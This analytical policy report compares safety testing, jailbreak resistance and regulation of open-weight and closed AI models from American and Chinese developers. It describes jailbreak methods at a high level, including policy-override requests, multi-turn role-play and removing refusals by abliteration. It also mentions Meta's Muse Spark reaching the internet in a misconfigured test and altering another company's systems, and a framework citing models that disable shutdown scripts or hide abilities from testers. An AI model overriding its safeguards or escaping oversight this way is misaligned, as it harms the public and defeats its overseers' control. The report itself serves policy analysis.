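Politics has affected which models get tested, though that does not make the results wrong. A presidential plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". In NIST's list of the centre's publications, the assessments of individual open-weight models are of Chinese ones, and the 2025 study included gpt-oss only as a comparison. A similar study of Mistral's or Nvidia's models would do more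 to separate the effect of country from that of openness than another study of DeepSeek. Concordia AI has ties to Chinese developers, having taken payment from DeepSeek and written a framework with Z.ai.

### What the tests of Kimi measured

Moonshot's Kimi models have had less testing of their safeguards than the number of official studies suggests. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, programming, science, mathematics and political censorship, but not whether the model refused dangerous requests. CAISI (2026) likewise tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for ability and cost. These evaluations show how much harm a model might be able to do, but not how readily it would help someone do it.

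The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered both, though only for hacking. The model's safeguards had not held it back, but NIST put its ability well below that of the best closed models, though above that of GLM-5.2:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained the power to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | Not reported | 20 of 41 on average |
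| Average progress through a simulated attack with 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The simulated attack targets a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models in six and seven. The network had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model would succeed against a well-run company. Failure is not a sign of good safeguards either. According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, a model may stall in such tests because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or cannot plan through a long task.

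In this test too, the testers had switched off the filters on the closed American models, so the table compares what the models can do, not what a criminal could get from them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI draws the same distinction between capability and risk in The Next Web.

A weaker model can be more dangerous than a stronger one whose provider filters out attacks. If a closed model could complete the simulated attack in 70% of attempts, but its provider's filters stopped 90% of those attempts, an attacker would succeed 7% of the time. Kimi K3 succeeded 10% of the time and did not refuse. If the filters stopped only half the attempts, the attacker would succeed 35% of the time with the closed model, making it much more useful than Kimi K3. The result depends on how well the filters resist people who are trying to evade them.

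### Closed models often give way to jailbreaks

Closed models vary widely in this respect. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI had broken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. The results show that two American companies with full control of their services had left many ways to bypass their safeguards, and an attacker needs only one that the company has not yet blocked. The number of jailbreaks found depends on how hard the testers looked, so it does not prove that Grok and Gemini are weaker than models tested less thoroughly.

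ByteDance's closed flagship, Doubao 1.8, has similar trouble. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 study of several leading models, describes it as particularly brittle. It often complied when a user simply told it to override its policy. Other models in the study tended to fail when their refusals weakened over several turns, or when role-play and complicated formatting hid what the user wanted.

The same study compared two image generators, which differed more in their method of protection than in their results. Google's Nano Banana Pro produced safe images in 52% of tests and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 in 40%. Google's model quietly changes a dangerous prompt to draw something milder, whereas ByteDance's either blocks the prompt or lets it through. Both did badly with violent and disturbing content.

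Anthropic's models have resisted attacks better, although some of the evidence comes from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested simple ways to bypass the safeguards in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated hacking tests, but none worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

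Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in this result. It also compared a model without filters to models with them. But the finding agrees in direction with CAISI's and SaferAI's work on GLM-5.2. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 evidently did not make the model's refusals robust to simple tricks.

### After somebody alters the weights

None of these comparisons included altered copies of the open models. CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals intact and treats the results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. Someone with the weights can avoid the need for jailbreaks by using abliteration, a method that finds and removes the internal pattern behind a model's refusals.

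Differences in training may therefore matter much less after alteration. Suppose one open model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and another refuses 20%. If abliteration brings both down to almost nothing, the first company's better training protects people only from users who run the unaltered model. The remaining differences between the models are mostly in what they know and can do. By that measure, gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models could be much closer than they were in the 2025 jailbreak test.

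Altering a model can also make it safer. Huawei and Zhejiang University modified DeepSeek-R1, which did poorly in CAISI's study, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to Ticong, Huawei says the new version blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better. They could do this because the model's weights were public. Customers of a closed model usually have to wait for its developer to make such a fix.

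The software around a model has a similar effect. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including an AI agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A bank that runs an open model without internet access removes some dangers that refusal tests would not detect. A developer that publishes weights leaves those decisions to thousands of strangers, so its model may behave differently in each deployment.

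### Which differences follow release strategy, country or developer

Open-weight models run without filters and users can alter them, whatever country they come from, and this applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Open and closed models differ most on practical hacking tasks, where trained refusals help least because an attacker's request looks much like a defender's.

The case for country as the better predictor is weaker than the official American studies suggest. In the July 2026 biology test, all the Chinese models answered more sensitive questions than all the American ones, but the Chinese models were open and unfiltered, while the American ones were closed and filtered. Had CAISI included gpt-oss, an open American model, as it did in 2025, the test could have shown whether the gap came from openness or from something else. The 2025 jailbreak results suggest that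 openness is not the explanation, but they compare only one Chinese developer with two American ones.

Political answers differ more clearly by country. In NIST's 2025 study, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. DeepSeek's slant remained when the testers ran the weights on their own machines, so it came from training rather than a filter. Chinese developers can evidently shape a model's behavior before releasing its weights, so open release alone doesn't explain the lack of refusals in practical hacking tasks. However, hacking is harder to separate from legitimate work than a political subject is.

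Jailbreak resistance varies more by individual developer than by openness or country. The Future of Life Institute's index (2025) draws on scores from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick (0.66) scored about the same as Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.65), and DeepSeek's open R1 (0.47) did better than xAI's closed Grok-4 (0.40). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. In a new calculation from these six scores, being open or closed explains 15% of the spread and being American or Chinese explains 19%, while a random split would explain 20% on average. Separating OpenAI and Anthropic from the other four explains 81%. That grouping was chosen after seeing the scores, but Concordia AI found the same two companies ahead on jailbreaks in a much larger set of models.

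## Do governments ask different things of open and closed developers?

The binding rules on severe risks apply mainly to large developers, whether or not they publish their models' weights. Law is the most direct way for a country to shape its developers' safety practice, but these rules depend more on where a company does business than on where it comes from.

The table gives the main rules as of early December 2026.

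| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | Duties on severe risks | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | Less paperwork for smaller models, no relief for the largest |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of very large models, mainly those with high revenue | A published framework, test summaries and incident reports | None |
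| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Nearly the same developers | Similar, with faster incident reports | None |
| US federal review | Voluntary | Developers of leading models | Government review before release | Reportedly exempts the model |
| China's rules on generative AI | Binding | Services for the public in mainland China | No required test for dangerous capabilities | Duties attach to the service, not the download |
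| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Developers, service providers and users | Recommendations | Different weaknesses noted for open and closed models |

### The European exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and applies to American and Chinese companies that offer them in the EU. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model information about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and architecture, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary of these.

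Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, an open-weight model does not qualify if its licence limits use to research or sets extra conditions for users above a certain size. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets the guidelines, but Moonshot's and Meta's licences probably do not, because they set special terms for large companies.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could harm people across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add models below that line. A common estimate is:

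calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word fragment × word fragments of training text

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, also open-weight, used 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times the threshold. V3 stayed out of the strictest category because of DeepSeek's efficiency, not its licence. Newer Chinese flagships are much larger, and some have probably crossed the threshold.

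Publishing the weights of such a model does not show regulators whether it could help someone build a weapon, and the developer cannot withdraw them if it could. According to the Act's preamble, regulators especially need early notice of planned open releases because providers may find it harder to comply once the weights are out. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it (including by attacking it), reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases.

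A developer can avoid these duties by staying out of the European market, which is easier to do formally with an open model. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, although Europeans can still download the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that builds such a model into a product for Europe takes on the provider's duties.

People who modify open models generally don't take on the provider's duties. The guidelines treat them as providers only if they use more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so only the original developer has a legal duty to plan for that removal.

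### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act describes these duties only briefly, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply, or show it some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A signatory promises to:

1. Write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
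2. Examine four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.
3. Decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, and add safeguards or hold it back if it exceeds that level.
4. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of launch.
5. Report serious incidents, within two days if the model was involved in a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days if someone died.

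Open and closed developers make the same promises, but two of those promises work differently once the weights are public. The first is that safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and retraining to a degree that suits how the company distributes the model. This is much harder for an open-weight developer, since nobody has a reliable defence against retraining. The second is to protect the weights from theft, a duty that ends when the company publishes them. Özcan and colleagues add that, because an open model is hard to monitor after release, the Code instead encourages work before release and clear warnings to the businesses that use it.

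The chapter also covers who inside a company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring that the system works. The framework must describe who holds each role, and those people need enough staff, money, information and computing power. DeepSeek's ethics committee would fill the oversight role, but a committee of managers would provide only weak assurance.

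The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

The signatures do not follow release strategy. Mistral publishes its flagship's weights and signed, while Meta, which also published its flagship's weights at the time, did not sign. Signing is also a poor predictor of whether a developer publishes its safety framework. Meta had published one without signing, and Mistral signed but had published none by June 2026. Mistral has not necessarily broken its commitment, because signatories give the full framework to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where that is needed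 to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may also consider its models below the threshold. Its F for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index could therefore mean that it has no framework or that it has not made its framework public.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Act sets the limit at whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for a small open-weight developer than for Google. Models on the market before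 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties. Mätzler represents such providers in the EU and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

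It is unclear how closely the Office can check the answers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). They can at least download an open-weight model without asking the developer for access. But a developer without offices or income in Europe has less to fear from a fine, and taking an open model off the market does not remove the copies people already have.

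### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and any role outside evaluators played.

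The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk must come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

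Publishing the weights does not change these duties. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which covers both open releases and APIs. The thresholds for computing power and revenue matter more. By the estimate above, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with less than half the computing power needed to fall under California's law, though well above the European threshold. A lean start-up could also stay below California's revenue limit. Alibaba exceeds it, but California might struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company that only publishes weights.

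SB 53 does not specify how to test a model or what level of danger is unacceptable. A company can write a lax framework and comply by following it, as xAI's generous limit on dishonesty suggests. But the law makes it harder to release a model without publishing any assessment, as Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It would have banned the release of any model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban could have affected open releases most, because developers can do so little about an open model once it is released. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator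 will oversee them.

### A federal review that leaves out open weights

The Trump administration introduced a voluntary safety review for leading models in 2026. Little about it is public, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against a different proposal, to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion gave them more than they needed.

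If this account is right, the review treats open and closed developers more differently than any of the other rules do, and it is more lenient on open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. MacCarthy calls the programme voluntary "in name only", because the government could impose export controls on a company that refused. A developer could in principle avoid that pressure by publishing its weights. This would be odd in the case of Meta's Muse Spark. During a test of the closed version 1.1, the model reached the internet because a testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which MacCarthy argues needed at least the same scrutiny.

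Reviewing an open model before release is useful because the review can measure what the model could do without its safeguards, and the results could be grounds for stopping the release. Many people object that such a review is pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered because somebody had already removed its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. This is only partly convincing, since a closed developer can monitor what its customers train and cut them off.

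For that to work, a government would have to be willing to ban a model that failed. MacCarthy thinks a ban could work reasonably well because Hugging Face and the big cloud companies would have to obey it. This is plausible for a model with trillions of parameters, since few people own the hardware to run one, but a ban would do little to stop people from using a model that runs on a home computer. A ban would also have no force abroad, so MacCarthy wants cooperation with China and proposes that all models, open or closed, pass American safety checks before they can enter the American market.

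CAISI has tested several open models despite the exemption, but the US government had no say in the models' release.

### What Chinese law requires

China regulates generative AI more closely than the United States does, but mainly for other reasons. The Interim Measures of 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to use lawful training data, protect users' rights and block prohibited content. Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most chatbots, must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

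A 2024 technical document from a Chinese standards committee describes the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must decline at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The last condition is sensible because it catches models that refuse too much, and many Western safety benchmarks lack it. The prohibited content ranges from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and leaks of personal data. The procedure does not measure whether a model could help to build a biological weapon or break into a network.

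Özcan and colleagues note that the Interim Measures apply to open and closed models alike. But the duties fall on companies that offer a service. A company that runs a model in a Chinese chatbot is serving the Chinese public, but it is less clear that one that only posts the weights on an American website is doing so. DeepSeek and Moonshot do both, so they have reason to train a single model that meets the domestic rules. Webster points out that some political restrictions are already in the weights when a company releases them, which fits NIST's finding that DeepSeek's slant persisted in the downloaded model. Beijing's content rules have thus affected a safeguard that survives open release. If Beijing wrote rules on weapons or hacking, they might also lead to safeguards that survive release.

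SemiAnalysis argues that a Chinese developer can meet every rule without running any dangerous-capability evaluations. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index credit Chinese law with giving companies stronger baseline accountability on some indicators, such as labelling. Both can be right, because the reviewers are writing about matters the law covers, not about those evaluations.

More rules may be coming. Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). These problems matter to users, but testing for them would not fill the gap that SemiAnalysis describes. The essay *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk* argues that Beijing should pass a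 binding rule at least as strong as SB 53, because it would be cheap, protect China's own people and rulers, and make China's appeals for international cooperation more believable. The essay, which predates DeepSeek's policy, says every leading Chinese company was then less careful and less open than even xAI.

### China's Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives severe risks more weight than the binding rules do. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards on AI, drafted the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. It describes models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities from testers or break out of a test environment into real systems. It also calls for research into shared principles for handling catastrophic AI risks.

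The framework treats open and closed models even-handedly. It criticises closed models because the company alone designs their safety mechanisms, which makes the rules opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. It also warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Regulators are to grade risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Whether the weights are public is not a criterion, although publishing them would tend to make a system spread more widely.

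The framework is non-binding guidance. In a television interview that 华侨网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar 文禹衡 (Wen Yuheng) called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. The interviewer noted that it also lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. This shifts part of the responsibility to users, whom a developer of open weights cannot supervise. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the previous version might preview future standards and possibly regulations. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to follow the framework early, even though they cannot be fined for waiting.

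### Will Beijing restrict open releases?

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or less formal means, so Webster concludes that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China prestige and users abroad, and they put pressure on American companies' prices. They also help start-ups that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves.

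Webster doubts some observers' prediction that China will crack down on open models once dissidents can use them to get around censorship. Running a leading model at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. Webster considers a serious hacking threat to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

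*China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, predicts what would happen when a Chinese company first matched Mythos. It cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Three of the article's writers put the chance of an ordinary release with little state intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%, and the chance of a staged release, in which ministries and trusted companies get the model first, at 45% to 65%. A fourth thought it most likely that the state would keep the model to itself.

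The most pessimistic of the three about open release argued that the state's benefits from it are diffuse, while the harms fall on a security service that does not want everyone to be able to hack. A colleague answered that Kimi K3 was released without any fuss, and Chinese regulators do not seem to check releases for hacking or biological skills. Another questioned the advice leaders receive, because nearly everyone qualified to brief them has a stake in the industry.

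Events since then have favoured those who expected little interference. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Claude Mythos 5 at network attacks, and no public order stopped it. But ChinaTalk notes that developers talk to regulators informally, so officials may have influenced Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from the training data, or Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Such pressure would be an effect of the developer's country that a comparison of written laws could not detect.

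### Which frameworks followed a deadline?

If law drives safety frameworks, companies should publish them shortly before they have to. The dates fit this for some companies.

| Document | Date | Nearest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | September 2023 to May 2024 | No legal deadline |
| Meta's and Microsoft's first frameworks, xAI's draft | February 2025 | A voluntary pledge, due that month |
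| xAI's finished framework | August 20, 2025 | EU duties had begun 18 days earlier |
| Meta's newer framework | Spring 2026 | SB 53 in force since January, EU enforcement due in August |
| OpenAI's account of how its work fits the EU Code | Reported July 31, 2026 | EU enforcement two days later |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's open-weight framework | November 2026 | None known |
| DeepSeek's policy | December 3, 2026 | None known |

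The three companies with the best safety grades wrote their frameworks before any law required one, so legal deadlines cannot explain why they started, though they may explain later additions. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported OpenAI's account of this alignment just before the European Commission gained the power to impose fines.

The voluntary pledge is a better test of whether country or release strategy matters more, because open and closed developers made the same promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, seven of the companies that the AI Safety Index later graded promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Meta, whose flagship was then open-weight, published its framework on time. xAI, whose flagship was closed, had only a draft. Mistral and Z.ai, both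 open-weight developers, had still published nothing sixteen months after the deadline. Meta kept the promise while releasing open weights, so openness is unlikely to be the main reason that Mistral and Z.ai did not. However, both are also far smaller than Meta, and a small company can easily put off a pledge that carries no penalties.

DeepSeek had no known legal duty to publish its policy, but European law may have influenced it. The policy concerns "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, and its four areas are nearly the same as the four that the Code of Practice makes compulsory. DeepSeek posted a summary, which is the form the Code calls for when signatories publish their frameworks. About a week earlier, it had released an outside assessment, which the Code also encourages. The policy appeared a little over three months after the AI Office sent its first requests for information, though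 it is not publicly known whether DeepSeek received one. If it did, European law would help explain a Chinese company's framework, and where a developer's models are used would matter as well as where the developer is based.

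## Does distance from the frontier explain the difference better?

European and Californian law place their heaviest duties on developers of the most capable, or frontier, models. Even without a law, a developer might take more precautions with such a model because it can do more harm. The companies with the strongest models are American and keep their weights private. Country and release strategy may therefore predict safety practice only because both correlate with being at the frontier.

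Some evidence fits this explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Meta tested its strong closed model, Muse Spark, more than its weaker open model, Muse Glimmer. In October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top places on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The same three companies had the best grades in July's AI Safety Index, and separating them from the rest explained more of the variation in grades than country or release strategy did.

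### The argument from marginal risk

A developer behind the leaders can argue that its release adds little danger, because stronger models already exist. This is an argument about marginal risk, which a developer would estimate roughly as follows:

1. List what attackers can already use, including other models, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools.
2. Estimate how much harm they would do with those.
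3. Estimate how much harm they would do if they also had the new model, including copies with the refusals removed.
4. Subtract the estimate in step 2 from the estimate in step 3.

Suppose one kind of attack would cause $100 million of damage a year without the new model and $102 million with it. The marginal risk is $2 million a year, even if most attackers switch to the new model, because they would have done nearly all the damage anyway.

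The argument can justify lighter safeguards, but not skipping the tests. A developer has to measure a model's dangerous skills to know that they trail those of other models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A low general ranking does not establish this. Z.ai reported in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

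Bengio and colleagues object that small additions accumulate. If each release raises the total risk by 3%, twenty releases raise it by about 81% (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81). A rule that blocks only releases adding more than 5% would allow all twenty. They also warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate because it depends on what people do with a model after its release.

As with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the answer depends on which existing models attackers can use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They judge that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download a few months later, was also strong at building complete attacks. GLM-5.3 may have added no new capability compared with Mythos Preview, but criminals did not have Mythos Preview, so for them GLM-5.3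 could be a large improvement on what they had.

Price matters too, because an open model can add risk by making an existing skill cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of hacking tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could both solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28.

### How far open-weight models trail

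AISI published these costs in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the lag in hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a person with some technical background could do to ones that require an expert. It then matched each open-weight model with closed models that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases.

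At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched two closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran each model ten times on the simulated 32-step attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. In that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

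The estimate covers only hacking, and only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In its December report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

To measure the lag in general capability, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows each day until a better open model comes out, so estimates also depend on the date used to calculate it.

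| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, from release to release | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking, as of that month | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, as of December 3 | About 3 months |

All four estimates compare models that the public or outside testers could use. Closed developers may have had stronger models in private for months, so their real lead is probably longer. A company that tests its private models also encounters new dangers earlier than these estimates imply.

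### Did precautions grow as Chinese models caught up?

Two models from the Chinese company Z.ai provide the closest thing to an experiment. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out within about two months of each other, both with open weights and built on the same base model. The main difference was that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for longer and in more varied settings, which made it much better at hacking. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and added filters, monitoring and training to refuse malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Country and release strategy can't explain the change, because they were the same for both models.

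Moonshot's and Alibaba's data removal and DeepSeek's policy followed between October and early December. The timing fits the idea that developers become more careful as their models become more dangerous.

But the distance to the frontier had hardly changed. By Raschka's measure, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when Meta published the weights in July 2024, almost as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta did not publish a safety framework until seven months later. A model 70 days behind the frontier could do more harm in 2026 than in 2024, so absolute capability fits the timing better than distance from the frontier does.

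A capability lag of a few months does not explain how long the Chinese developers waited to publish safety frameworks. The three leading American companies had all published theirs by May 2024. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind the frontier, meaning that the first public closed model to reach its level came out in September 2024. So by January 2025 DeepSeek already had a more capable model than any the American companies had released when they wrote their frameworks, yet it did not publish its own policy until almost two years later.

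Developers also responded differently to greater capability. Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking skills, whereas Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai argued that defenders needed an open tool, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks usually overcame GLM-5.3's refusals.

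Other things could have prompted these precautions. In August, Washington was considering how to regulate open models. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that DeepSeek's policy came soon after Concordia AI's shutdown tests. But a company that paid for those tests was probably already working on the problem.

### Capable companies with weak or weakening commitments

Capability alone does not make companies careful. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety results, and a year later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure linking bad test results to release decisions. Nvidia is an exception in the other direction. Its open models rank below Amazon's Ergo, and so are well behind the frontier, but it had published a framework in 2025.

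Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pledges to pause, which is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. The companies had promised to stop if a model came close to a danger threshold, whatever their competitors did. Their models were becoming more capable when they retreated, so if the explanation were right, the pledges should have become firmer. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic made its change in the third version of its safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse it.

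Competition is a likely reason. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But the proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies, in both China and the United States, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. This reasoning resembles the argument from marginal risk, in which a trailing developer says that its release adds little because others are ahead. A leader can similarly say that stopping alone would achieve little because others are close behind. Each may be right about its own decision, but no developer will stop if they all reason this way.

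A company that weakens its safety pledge may still pause training. 刘 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. Both companies did more than their weakened pledges required. But without a firm pledge, outsiders have no standard to cite if either company decides not to pause next time.

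Capability seems to increase testing and safeguards more than it increases binding commitments. The retreat from pause pledges is weak evidence about the effect of a developer's country, because the Chinese developers in the index had no published frameworks to retreat from.

### Money, staff, customers and beliefs

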